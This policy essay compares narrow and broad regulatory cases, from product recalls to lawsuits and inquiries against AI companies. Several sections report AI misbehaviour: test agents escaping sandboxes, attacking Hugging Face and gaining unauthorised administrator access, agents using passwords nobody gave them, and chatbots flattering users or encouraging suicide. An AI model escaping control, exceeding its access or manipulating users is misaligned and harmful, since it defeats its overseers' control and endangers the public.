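In 2009 Fisher-Price began selling the Rock 'n Play, a padded seat that held a sleeping baby at an angle of about 30 degrees. A baby's head can fall forward at that angle and block the airway. A baby who rolls over may also be unable to lift its face clear of the padding.

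On 5 April 2019 the CPSC and Fisher-Price warned the public that ten babies aged three months or older had died in Rock 'n Play sleepers after rolling over while unrestrained. Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, then reported more than 30 deaths, some of them of younger babies. The warning had defined the problem too narrowly, by the babies' age and how they died. Fisher-Price recalled all 4.7 million Rock 'n Plays a week after the warning.

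The recall did not cover similarly shaped sleepers from other companies. Kids II recalled 694,000 sleepers two weeks later, after five deaths. Four more companies recalled about 165,000 in January 2020, without any reported deaths. The CPSC had received reports of 73 deaths in inclined sleep products between January 2005 and June 2019. It could not show that the incline caused every death, since some babies die in their sleep on flat mattresses.

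The CPSC adopted a rule for the whole market in June 2021, two years after the Fisher-Price recall, and it took effect a year later. The rule covers products sold for infants up to five months old to sleep in, unless another federal sleep standard applies. These products must meet the standard for bassinets, and the sleep surface may not tilt more than 10 degrees. Congress separately banned steeper sleepers from November 2022.

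Neither step removed the old sleepers from people's homes. When Fisher-Price announced its recall again in January 2023, reported deaths had risen to about 100. Many happened before the original recall, but at least eight happened after it.

The rule also applies only to products sold for sleep, but babies fall asleep in rockers and other seats too. In June 2022 the CPSC and Fisher-Price warned of at least 13 deaths in the company's infant rockers between 2009 and 2021. An AI rule could leave a similar gap if it covered only chatbots sold as companions, because people also confide in general-purpose assistants.

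Importers can also supply a dangerous product that no domestic recall covers. NHTSA's *Low Completion Rates on 'Do Not Drive' Warning* links to an investigation of airbag inflators illegally imported from China, which the agency associates with at least ten deaths. These inflators would remain in use even if every Takata inflator were replaced. In April 2026, the transport department was considering a permanent ban on the sale of the imported inflators.

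### An illustration of how much harm comes back

Suppose a type of product injures 100 people a year, and three failure classes account for 60 of the injuries. An agency closes a case on each class, and every remedy works completely. If nothing came back, 40 injuries a year would remain. But if half of the 60 injuries reappear elsewhere, the total is 70, and the three cases together have cut injuries by only 30 per cent.

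The cases reduce total harm by *s* × (1 − *r*), where *s* is the share of harm the three classes caused and *r* is the fraction of that harm that reappears. Here the reduction is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3. If all the harm reappears, the reduction is zero. If the replacement is more dangerous than the original, *r* can exceed 1, which means the cases increase total harm.

An agency can estimate *s* if it has a representative sample of injuries, as the CPSC does from its hospitals. Investigators could sort the sampled injuries by failure class and calculate each class's share. Complaints are a poorer basis because people are more likely to report some failures than others. No agency has a representative sample of harm from chatbots, so agencies could estimate only each class's share of reported harm.

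The fraction that reappears, *r*, is harder to measure because it depends on how many injuries would have happened without the cases. Investigators can measure parts of it by counting failures in repaired products, testing the replacements, and checking whether customers moved to a rival with the same fault. These measurements will probably underestimate *r* because they miss any new form of the failure that nobody thought to look for.

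The yearly total of injuries is easier to count, but it can mislead unless it is divided by the number of users. If the number of users doubled after the cases closed, the 70 injuries would become 140, even though each user's risk would still be 30 per cent lower than before.

The example also gives a way to judge whether a wider inquiry is worth the effort. The three narrow cases prevent an average of 10 injuries each. If a wider inquiry reduced the fraction that reappears from a half to a quarter, the agency would prevent 45 injuries instead of 30. One and a half more narrow cases would also prevent those extra 15 injuries. An agency with many equally good narrow cases waiting should therefore widen its inquiry only if doing so takes fewer resources than one and a half more narrow cases.

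### How agencies widen a case

An agency can send the same questions to every company that uses a suspect part. In March 2016, Senator Bill Nelson wrote to 14 vehicle makers about Takata inflators, according to Senate Commerce Committee staff. The replies showed that four were still selling new cars with inflators they would later have to recall. NHTSA also coordinated repairs across companies through a November 2015 remedy order, which required 12 vehicle makers to fix the highest-risk cars first, whichever company had built them.

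In AI, the shared part might be a base model, a set of training data, or a contractor that supplies remote assistants. The FTC can order a group of companies to answer written questions without first suspecting any of them of breaking the law. If it made each company run the same test conversations, it would learn whether one product was unusually bad or the whole market had the problem.

A consent order can cover the processes inside a company that allowed a failure. Takata's order required an independent monitor, chosen by NHTSA, for five years. Takata owed $70 million of its $200 million penalty in cash, and the rest would fall due if it broke its commitments or if the agency found more violations. According to an NHTSA fact sheet, parts of the deferred amount depended on meeting deadlines for phasing out the propellant and on signing no new contracts to supply it. The monitor could check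 both of these specific conditions.

An order against an AI company could likewise require it to log every report of the failure, test related behaviour before each release, and keep the results for inspection. A company can agree to more in a settlement than a court might impose, but the terms still need to be exact enough to enforce.

Orders about internal processes can also produce paperwork without much protection. In 2012 the FTC ordered Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme, with regular outside assessments. While the order was in force, the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of Facebook users, and the assessors still reported that the company's privacy controls were working. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. An agency should therefore check how the product behaves as well as whether the company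 has followed its procedures.

Rules apply most broadly because they bind companies the agency has never investigated, including ones that don't yet exist. They also seem to take the longest, since three years passed between the first sleeper recall and an enforceable rule.

### When an agency should widen a case

Some findings should prompt an agency to widen a case even though the company has complied with the original remedy.

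| What investigators find | Likely explanation | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| A repaired product fails in the same way | The fix was incomplete, or the cause is deeper | The cause of each new incident, and whether the repair used the same part or training |
| A product outside the recall fails | The company has misunderstood the cause | Everything that shares the suspected cause |
| Users move to a closely related product | The replacement may carry the same risk | The replacement, using the original tests |
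| A rival's product fails the same tests | The problem belongs to the market | Every maker, and possibly a rule |

One incident can be enough to cast doubt on a company's explanation if that explanation rules it out. If bad propellant from a single plant had caused all the Takata ruptures, no inflator from another plant should have ruptured, so one confirmed case would have been a good reason to question the explanation. The 2009 ruptures were weaker evidence, since Honda might have left some cars with the faulty batch off its recall list. They justified the recall query NHTSA opened, but probably not yet a recall of every inflator with the propellant.

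The agency needs to decide how many recurrences will reopen a case when nobody expects the failure to be eliminated. Suppose a company says that its update will reduce a city's school bus violations to an average of two a term. If violations occur independently at that rate, six or more in a term would happen by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. The agency could state in its closing letter that six violations in a term will reopen the case. It would then have less room to excuse a poor result later, and the company would know the threshold in advance.

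The more severe the failures, the fewer the agency should require before it widens a case. Waiting for six cars to pass a stopped bus makes sense only if nobody has been hit. The agency should also widen a case when a company has withheld data, because it then can't reliably estimate how far the problem extends. In its 2015 settlement with Takata, NHTSA found that the company had supplied selective, incomplete or inaccurate data since at least 2009.

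Widening a recall too soon has drawbacks, because the more products an agency wants to recall, the more evidence it will need that they share a defect. In 2023 NHTSA asked ARC Automotive, another supplier, to recall 67 million inflators after a small number had ruptured. ARC refused, arguing that the ruptures were isolated manufacturing errors. Takata had said much the same in its early years, but ARC could still be right about its own product.

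An agency can order a narrow repair while a wider inquiry continues. NHTSA ordered repairs to the most dangerous Takata inflators in 2015, while scientists were still working out exactly why they ruptured. Its administrator, Mark Rosekind, said in a 2016 announcement from the U.S. Department of Transportation that acting early had saved a year. An agency could likewise make a company fix the behaviour already proved in its AI product while investigators look for the same cause elsewhere.

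### What repeated cases can teach rule-makers

Supporters of narrow cases can reply that an agency can learn what rule to write from failures that keep returning. The inclined sleepers are good evidence for this. In 2017, before the recalls, the CPSC proposed a federal rule based on the industry's voluntary standard, which allowed sleepers to tilt up to 30 degrees. After the recalls, it considered research it had commissioned from Erin Mannen, a biomechanics researcher then at the University of Arkansas. Mannen's team measured how babies moved and used their muscles on different surfaces, and found that none of the inclined sleepers it tested was safe for sleep. In late 2019 the CPSC replaced its proposal with one that limited the tilt to 10 degrees. Had it finished the earlier rule, it would have given federal approval to an angle that later proved dangerous.

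The lesson followed serious harm, though, and some of it was already known. Paediatricians had long advised parents to put babies to sleep on a firm, flat surface. The recalls brought public attention and a reason to commission research, but the CPSC could have ordered the same tests years earlier.

Agencies also don't always turn their cases into rules. As Mashaw and Harfst describe, NHTSA came to rely on recalls instead of ambitious rules, and in some years it has recalled more vehicles than Americans bought new. An agency can reduce the risk of never writing a rule by setting itself a deadline. For example, after a third case on the same failure, it could have six months either to propose a rule or to publish its reasons for continuing case by case.

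## Cases brought against AI companies so far

Except in cases involving vehicles, authorities have acted against AI products mostly under general laws on consumer protection, privacy and online safety. These cases range in scope from one pharmacy chain's faulty face matching to the entire business of building advanced models. Only narrow cases have finished, but they are also among the oldest, so it is difficult to compare narrow and broad cases fairly.

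### Rite Aid's false matches

From 2012 to 2020 Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The system compared shoppers' faces with tens of thousands of stored images, many of them blurry shots from security cameras or employees' phones. When it reported a match, staff might follow or search the shopper, tell them to leave, or call the police.

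The FTC sued in December 2023, alleging that thousands of these matches were wrong. Over five days, the system issued more than 900 alerts for the same stored image in over 130 stores, from New York to Seattle. One person could hardly have visited all those stores in that time, so a judge would not have needed an expert to see that the system had failed. In another incident, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. The FTC also alleged that false matches were more likely in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group.

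The FTC did not give an overall error rate, probably because Rite Aid had never tracked how often its alerts were wrong. The agency made that failure part of its case, alleging that Rite Aid acted unfairly by using the system without testing its accuracy, checking image quality, training staff properly or recording mistakes. An agency can use this approach against any company that doesn't measure its own failures.

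Rite Aid settled at once, although it disputed the allegations. It paid no fine, but agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years and to delete the images and any software developed from them. Rite Aid had switched the system off in 2020, more than three years before the settlement, so the order mainly stopped it from starting again. The chain closed its last stores in October 2025.

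### Accuracy claims and a tool for writing reviews

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that uses generative AI to summarise patients' conditions for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals had supplied it with patient data. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate", or rate of serious false statements, below 0.001 per cent (one in 100,000). The Texas attorney general investigated under the state's consumer protection law and alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate.

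Such a low rate is very hard to demonstrate. If errors are independent, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 summaries in a row without a severe error to be 95 per cent confident of its claim. Someone would also have had to check each summary against the patient's records and decide whether any errors were severe.

Pieces settled in September 2024 but denied wrongdoing. For five years, if it advertises such figures, it must explain what they mean and how it calculated them. It must also tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. Texas did not allege that any patient had been hurt. Pieces paid no penalty and did not have to make its summaries more accurate. Disclosure may be enough for hospitals, which can test the software themselves or buy another product, but it would be much less help to someone at home asking a chatbot about their medication.

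The FTC's 2024 case against Rytr, an AI writing tool, had a narrow subject but lacked a record of failures. It concerned a feature that drafted customer reviews. The FTC alleged that the feature produced detailed reviews that had little to do with what the user had typed, and so gave people the means to deceive others. The agency did not identify a published false review, and two of its five commissioners dissented. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering the feature.

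In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside, concluding that the potential for misuse was not enough to show a breach of the law. The change of administration mattered, because the White House had told the agency to review orders that burdened AI. But because the FTC had relied on what the tool could do, the order was also easier to withdraw than one based on 900 false alerts would have been.

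### Grok and sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025 the social network X let users edit any posted picture with Grok, a chatbot made by X's parent company, xAI. Users began asking Grok to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis, and some of the pictures showed children.

Instances of this failure were unusually easy to count because Grok posted the images publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted in 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of these appeared to show children. The estimate for children is based on 101 images in the sample and has an error range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The group did not examine users' prompts and could not tell how many images showed real people who had not consented.

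Several authorities acted within eight weeks:

| Authority | Action in 2026 | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Investigation of X, 12 January | Online Safety Act |
| California attorney general | Investigation of xAI, 14 January, and a demand to stop two days later | State laws on intimate images, child abuse material and unfair competition |
| European Commission | Proceedings against X, 26 January | Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms |
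| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Investigation of X and xAI, 3 February | Data protection law |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | Inquiry into X, 17 February | EU data protection law |

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. On 23 January, 35 American attorneys general wrote to xAI demanding stronger action, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

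The choice of law limited what each regulator could examine. Ofcom said it could not investigate images that people made in the separate Grok app, because the Online Safety Act covers only some kinds of chatbot. But data protection regulators could look at how both companies had used people's photographs. So an agency may define a failure well and still lack the power to investigate it everywhere it happens.

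xAI restricted Grok's image tools on X to paying users on 9 January. Five days later, it said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters then gave the chatbot photographs of themselves and colleagues, sometimes warning it that the person had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. That is a fall from 82 to 67 per cent, small enough to be due to chance. Grok's public account on X had largely stopped producing such pictures, so xAI seems to have fixed the failure where everyone could see it and left much of it in place elsewhere.

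None of the five authorities in the table had issued a final decision by the end of February. xAI had changed the product under pressure from the investigations, the blocks and the public, and the effects of each are hard to separate.

In July 2026, the EU amended its AI Act to ban apps that "nudify" people and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The European Commission announced that the ban applied from 2 December, less than a year after the Grok images spread. The American rule on inclined sleepers took much longer. The EU was already amending the Act for other reasons, so the ban did not have to wait for a new law. Regulators can now act against other makers of such apps without having to rely on broader duties.

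### Florida's complaint against OpenAI

Some states have alleged many failures in a single lawsuit. Kentucky sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, in January 2026. Bloomberg Government described the state's complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own consumer and privacy laws.

Florida followed on 1 June with the first state suit against OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was dangerous. It cites posts telling parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, and advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm but allegedly don't mention that it can be wrong. Florida also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

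According to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, the suit's ten counts include deception, negligence, strict liability (responsibility for a dangerous product without proof of carelessness) and public nuisance (unreasonable interference with a right everyone shares, such as public safety). Florida relies partly on the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. It also alleges that the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025 used ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's Office has said prosecutors opened a separate criminal investigation after reading his conversations with the chatbot.

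According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, Florida wants the court to declare the sale of ChatGPT in the state a public nuisance. The state also wants OpenAI to stop describing ChatGPT as safe and to stop collecting minors' data without their parents' consent.

Some of Florida's evidence for unreliability is weaker than it looks. Florida cites an international study, led by the BBC, in which an average of about 45 per cent of answers about the news from four AI assistants had significant problems. The figure was about 36 per cent for ChatGPT and about 76 per cent for Google's Gemini, so the study would help OpenAI in a peer comparison. Florida also quotes false claims from a review of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Without more detail, these examples can show that the failure occurs but not how often.

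### The eight suits of October 2026

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes how the states coordinated the suits, used the same lawyers and copied long passages from one another. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman the same month, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. British Columbia had done so in September, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

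Together, Florida and the eight states allege at least eight kinds of failure. An agency could turn some of them into separate cases much more easily than others:

| Alleged failure | What investigators could examine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging suicide | Long test conversations with users who express despair | Proving what effect the answers had on a person who died |
| Helping people plan violence | Requests that reveal an intention to hurt someone | Many answers are harmless facts on their own |
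| Reinforcing delusions | Test conversations that clinicians label | Clinicians disagree about some cases |
| Dangerous medical advice | Questions for which doctors agree on an unsafe answer | Weighing the errors against the useful advice |
| Ordinary factual and financial errors | Questions with known answers | Every chatbot makes them |
| Dependence and weaker critical thinking | Studies of users over months or years | Separating the chatbot's effect from everything else in their lives |
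| Collecting children's data without consent | Age checks, consent forms and stored records | Showing which users are children |
| Agents attacking outside computers | Logs from the company's tests | Most victims are not OpenAI's customers |

The states allege that several of these failures arose because OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). That design could plausibly explain the delusions and the dependence, but it has little to do with a wrong tax answer or with agents breaking into a computer.

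The main legal claim connects the listed failures more closely. The states allege that OpenAI misled people about safety, so they can use every failure as evidence that its assurances were false, without having to prove a separate defect each time. Bernard and Hendrix list some of the assurances the states call a façade, including OpenAI's nonprofit status, an unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research, and the age ratings it chose for its app.

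This approach is less helpful when a judge has to write an order. OpenAI could answer a deception claim by changing only its advertising, so the states also want orders that make it modify ChatGPT and protect users better. They are seeking penalties and damages too. Unless the orders specify which behaviour must change and by how much, OpenAI can raise the same objection that defeated the FTC's order against LabMD. Xinhua reports that some of the demands would restrict self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. A judge who agrees that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice could easily decide that this demand goes too far.

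Florida, Texas and the eight states are suing in ten state court systems. OpenAI could win in one state and lose in another, or have to follow different orders about the same chatbot. It could probably comply with all of them by adopting the strictest terms everywhere, and a settlement with all the states would avoid the problem. In August 2026, nearly three years after dozens of states sued it, Meta agreed to such a settlement, adding child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram.

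OpenAI has also changed its product. In August 2026 it released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that all the allegations may predate that release, although the states doubt that the current version is any safer. In October, the watchdog group Common Sense Media reported that some of the protections did not work as intended. To establish whether the new version is safer, the states would have to repeat their tests on it for every failure they allege. A state alleging only one failure could finish much sooner.

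OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. Newsroom America also quotes it asking the states for policies that cover "the entire AI industry". That request has some merit for the failures that every chatbot shares, but it is a poor answer to the claim that OpenAI made false statements about its own product.

### California's suit over escaped AI agents

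California took a different approach to OpenAI, suing it in November 2026 mainly over one kind of failure, in which AI agents escape the company's test environments.

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI has said it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs of escaped agents in the preceding weeks.

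Other states had responded sooner. On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI a letter objecting that the company had run the agent without the filters it uses in its public products and had not confirmed that the test environment was sealed. Fourteen other states joined Iowa in telling OpenAI to stop all the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show it could run them responsibly, according to a statement from the office (2026). Iowa's October suit includes a separate count on agent testing.

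California says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It alleges that agents gained access to code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information, and that in one attack they obtained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. Like cars running red lights, this is a recurring type of failure, although the product was still being tested.

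The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how many test runs there were and what counted as an incident. Eighty escapes in a thousand runs would be alarming, but 80 in a hundred million might mean that the barriers usually hold. The incidents may also range from an agent opening a forbidden web page to a serious attack. California says it can't fill these gaps because OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents. In response to the state's subpoenas, the company supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Investigators with a precise definition know what to request, but a company can still refuse to provide it.

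Consumer law is an awkward fit for this failure because Hugging Face was a victim of the attack, not a customer misled by OpenAI's advertising. California therefore uses its unfair competition law against OpenAI's business practices and statements about safeguards, and public nuisance law against the danger to everyone else with a computer on the internet. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes a suit over both deceptive safety claims and risks to the public.

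Public nuisance law can reach harms that other laws miss, but its record is mixed. Ten California cities and counties used it against lead paint makers in a case that began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment over opioid marketing because it thought the state had stretched nuisance law too far.

The size of any penalty depends heavily on what the judge counts as a violation. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 for each one. If each of the 80 incidents is one violation, the maximum is $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If each misleading statement to a customer is a violation, the total could be far higher. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading material about pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

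According to Fortune, OpenAI has said it is reviewing what it calls "misaligned models" and has found nothing close to the July incident. The court has not yet ruled on any of California's claims. If the state wins, it could ask for a specific, testable order. For example, the order could require OpenAI to have outsiders try to break its test environment before each major experiment and to report every escape within a day.

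### The FTC inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC has started by investigating OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety practices as a whole. It opened its inquiry in the summer of 2026 and confirmed in mid-October that it had sent both companies civil investigative demands, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

Each demand is 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in probe* (Curi, 2026). On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It has sent similar demands to people at other AI companies and plans to send more. The FTC is relying on its general power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, and has not publicly accused either company of a specific violation.

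NHTSA's red-light letter to Tesla was also demanding, but it concerned one alleged defect, so Tesla could tell which crash records were relevant. A company that has to produce documents about its safeguards in general has many more records to search and more to dispute. Anthropic has told investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

The FTC's previous investigation of OpenAI is not encouraging. In 2023 the agency sent the company a 20-page demand for information about false statements ChatGPT made about real people and about a leak of users' data. More than three years later, it does not appear to have brought a case. Investigations are confidential, so it is unclear whether the FTC found no violation, lost interest or is still investigating.

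Still, investigators who ask broad questions can bring a narrow case later. The FTC might find in the incident reports that agents from both companies repeatedly used passwords nobody had given them, and sue over that alone. Outsiders could not have found this type of failure in public complaints. But the FTC will find it only if someone at the agency looks for patterns in the replies to its 50 pages of requests.

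### The nonprofits' suit to halt frontier development

Nonprofits, rather than a public authority, brought the broadest case. On 12 November 2026 four of them, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court. They want to stop the companies from developing more advanced models, and write that "Defendants must be stopped" in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

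The nonprofits begin with incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face and a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. They use these mainly to support a general argument that the companies don't fully understand their models and can't reliably control them, and that the danger will grow as the models become more capable.

Much of their evidence comes from the companies. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such statements are good evidence that the companies knew of a danger, but much weaker evidence of how large it is, because Amodei's figure is a personal judgment and there is no record of past catastrophes to calculate it from.

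The nonprofits use the same unfair competition law as California, but they can't collect penalties or damages under it. They also have to show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court made that easier in 2023, when it held that an organisation can qualify by diverting staff time and other resources to counter a threat to its mission.

The companies have another possible defence under an earlier California ruling, which bars the use of the unfair competition law against conduct that lawmakers have specifically permitted. California's 2025 law on advanced models requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the companies may argue that lawmakers therefore expected development to continue. The nonprofits can reply that setting conditions for an activity does not mean approving every dangerous way of doing it.

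Even a sympathetic judge would find the order hard to write. It would have to define an advanced model, specify whether the companies must stop training, testing or only releasing such models, and explain what evidence would let them resume. An order from one state's court would not bind developers abroad or companies outside the suit, so some of the work might move elsewhere. But an order that worked would prevent future models from causing any of the failures in the narrower cases, as well as failures nobody has thought of yet.

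### How the cases compare

| Case | Breadth | Legal basis | Status | Change in the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid | One failure | Federal consumer law | Settlement, December 2023 | System already off since 2020; five-year ban |
| Pieces | One accuracy claim | Texas consumer law | Settlement, September 2024 | New disclosures only |
| Rytr | One feature | Federal consumer law | Settlement in 2024, which the FTC withdrew in 2025 | Feature ban no longer in force |
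| Grok | One failure | Online safety, privacy and state laws | No final decision by the end of February 2026 | New limits within weeks, with large gaps |
| California v. OpenAI | One failure, in testing | Unfair competition and nuisance | Pending since November 2026 | Too early to tell |
| Florida, Texas and eight other states v. OpenAI | Several failures | Mainly state consumer law | Pending since June and October 2026 | Teen version in August, cause unclear |
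| FTC inquiry | Safety practices generally | Federal consumer law | Open since summer 2026 | Too early to tell |
| Nonprofits' suit | All frontier development | California unfair competition law | Pending since November 2026 | Too early to tell |

The narrow cases have had better results so far, but that may be largely because they are older. Rite Aid and Pieces settled two or three years ago, while the nonprofits filed their suit only last month. The broad cases could have very different results by 2029. Unsuccessful narrow investigations are also easy to overlook, because agencies often close them without an announcement.

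The companies' situations differed too. Rite Aid was already in bankruptcy when it settled, and it gave up a security tool, not its main business. Pieces had to explain a statistic. OpenAI has far more money for lawyers and is defending the design of its most important product. If it settled with one state on generous terms, every other state could use those terms as a starting point. OpenAI might have fought just as hard if Florida had sued only over medical advice.

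xAI changed Grok within weeks of the first complaints, when the investigations had barely begun. The images were public and embarrassing, and xAI could restrict the feature without retraining the whole model. A narrow failure that nobody outside the company could see would probably not have produced such a quick response.

Breadth does seem to explain the difference in the remedies. The FTC could tell Rite Aid to stop using facial recognition, which anyone could understand. The eight states want OpenAI to make ChatGPT safer, a demand that a judge will have to make much more exact. But no final order in the four narrow cases at the top of the table led to a lasting improvement in how well the AI worked. Rite Aid had already stopped using facial recognition, Pieces changed what it told customers, and the FTC withdrew its order against Rytr. xAI made its changes before any of the five authorities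 had reached a final decision.

None of these companies has fought a narrow AI case to judgment, so nobody yet knows whether such a case would succeed against a determined defence. California's suit may be the first good test.

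## Whether narrow cases are politically neutral

Narrow cases may leave less room for politics, as their supporters claim, but officials still choose which failure to pursue, which company to investigate and what remedy to demand. They can favour a political ally in each of these choices.

A precise definition of the failure limits the choice of remedy most. If the alleged defect is running red lights, the agency would struggle to justify a demand unrelated to traffic signals. The eight states suing OpenAI over many failures at once can justify a wider range of demands, and have asked for limits on self-improving models as well as safer answers. Even in a narrow case, officials can choose between a token penalty and a ruinous one.

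The definition has less effect on which company the agency pursues. Outsiders can run the same test on rival products and ask why the agency didn't pursue their makers, but the agency doesn't have to answer.

Officials choose which failure to target before they define it, so a narrow definition has no effect on that choice. Some failures are specific and easy to count but still divide the parties. Suppose hiring software rejects a larger share of Black applicants than white ones. Investigators can measure the gap precisely. Many Democrats would treat it as possible discrimination even if nobody intended it, but in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal results alone. Two honest officials could look at the same figures and disagree about whether there was a failure.

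### Failures that both parties pursue

In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about chatbots that held sexual conversations with children. Two Republicans, from Tennessee and South Carolina, and two Democrats, from Illinois and North Carolina, led the group, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders* (2025). The attorneys general were reacting to internal documents from Meta, but the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) lists 13 recipients, including xAI, Anthropic and several small makers of companion chatbots.

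Lawmakers have reached similar agreement on sexualised images. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The House of Representatives passed it by 409 votes to 2, and no senator objected.

Agreement on a law doesn't guarantee even-handed enforcement. The FTC enforces the 48-hour rule. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law for himself too, saying nobody was treated worse online. He may have been joking, but the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against image abuse, had already warned that platforms close to the administration might feel free to ignore the rule.

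These examples may also have attracted both parties more because of their subject than their narrowness, since almost everyone already condemned the sexual exploitation of children. Broad inquiries can attract both parties too. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* reports that 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 about its advertising, handling of data and minors, models' sycophancy and safety policies. New York and Colorado were among the leaders, according to ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*. Both states have Democratic attorneys general, but Democrats hold fewer than half of these offices nationwide, so a group of 42 must include many Republicans.

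### Missouri's case about a presidential ranking

In June 2025 a conservative group, the Media Research Center, asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. The next month Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's Republican attorney general, sent demands to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because some chatbots had put Trump last.

In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) argued that this ranking ignored objective facts, such as Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem. He added that a company that presented such answers as neutral might be deceiving consumers under Missouri law. He asked whether Microsoft had ever designed its algorithms to treat people differently because of their politics, and told the company to hand over all its documents on the training data, weighting and design that had led to the ranking.

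This failure class is well defined, but there is no accepted standard for the right answer. The behaviour is putting Trump last in response to a single question about presidents and antisemitism, which anyone can ask a hundred times and count the answers. The alleged harm is deception. Traffic law already required cars to stop at red lights before NHTSA investigated Tesla, but no law ranks presidents on antisemitism. Bailey's office supplied its own standard, and the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump* described the problem as "censorship targeted at our President".

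An official can check for this kind of bias by swapping the names. If Missouri would not have written to the companies about a chatbot that ranked Joe Biden last, it was protecting a politician rather than consumers. Swapping names makes no difference in a red-light case, because a car that runs the light is equally dangerous whoever is crossing the road.

Missouri also seems to have been careless about the evidence. Its letter to Microsoft said that three of the six chatbots, including Microsoft's Copilot, ranked Trump last and that one refused to answer. The press release named the three as ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini. The accounts can't both be right, so Missouri may have threatened Microsoft over an answer that Copilot never gave.

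Bailey's choice of companies also raised questions. The technology newsletter Platformer pointed out in *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* that he had not written to xAI, although its chatbot Grok had recently called itself "MechaHitler". An official worried about chatbots and antisemitism would probably have started with Grok, though Bailey could reply that the inquiry was about rankings of presidents.

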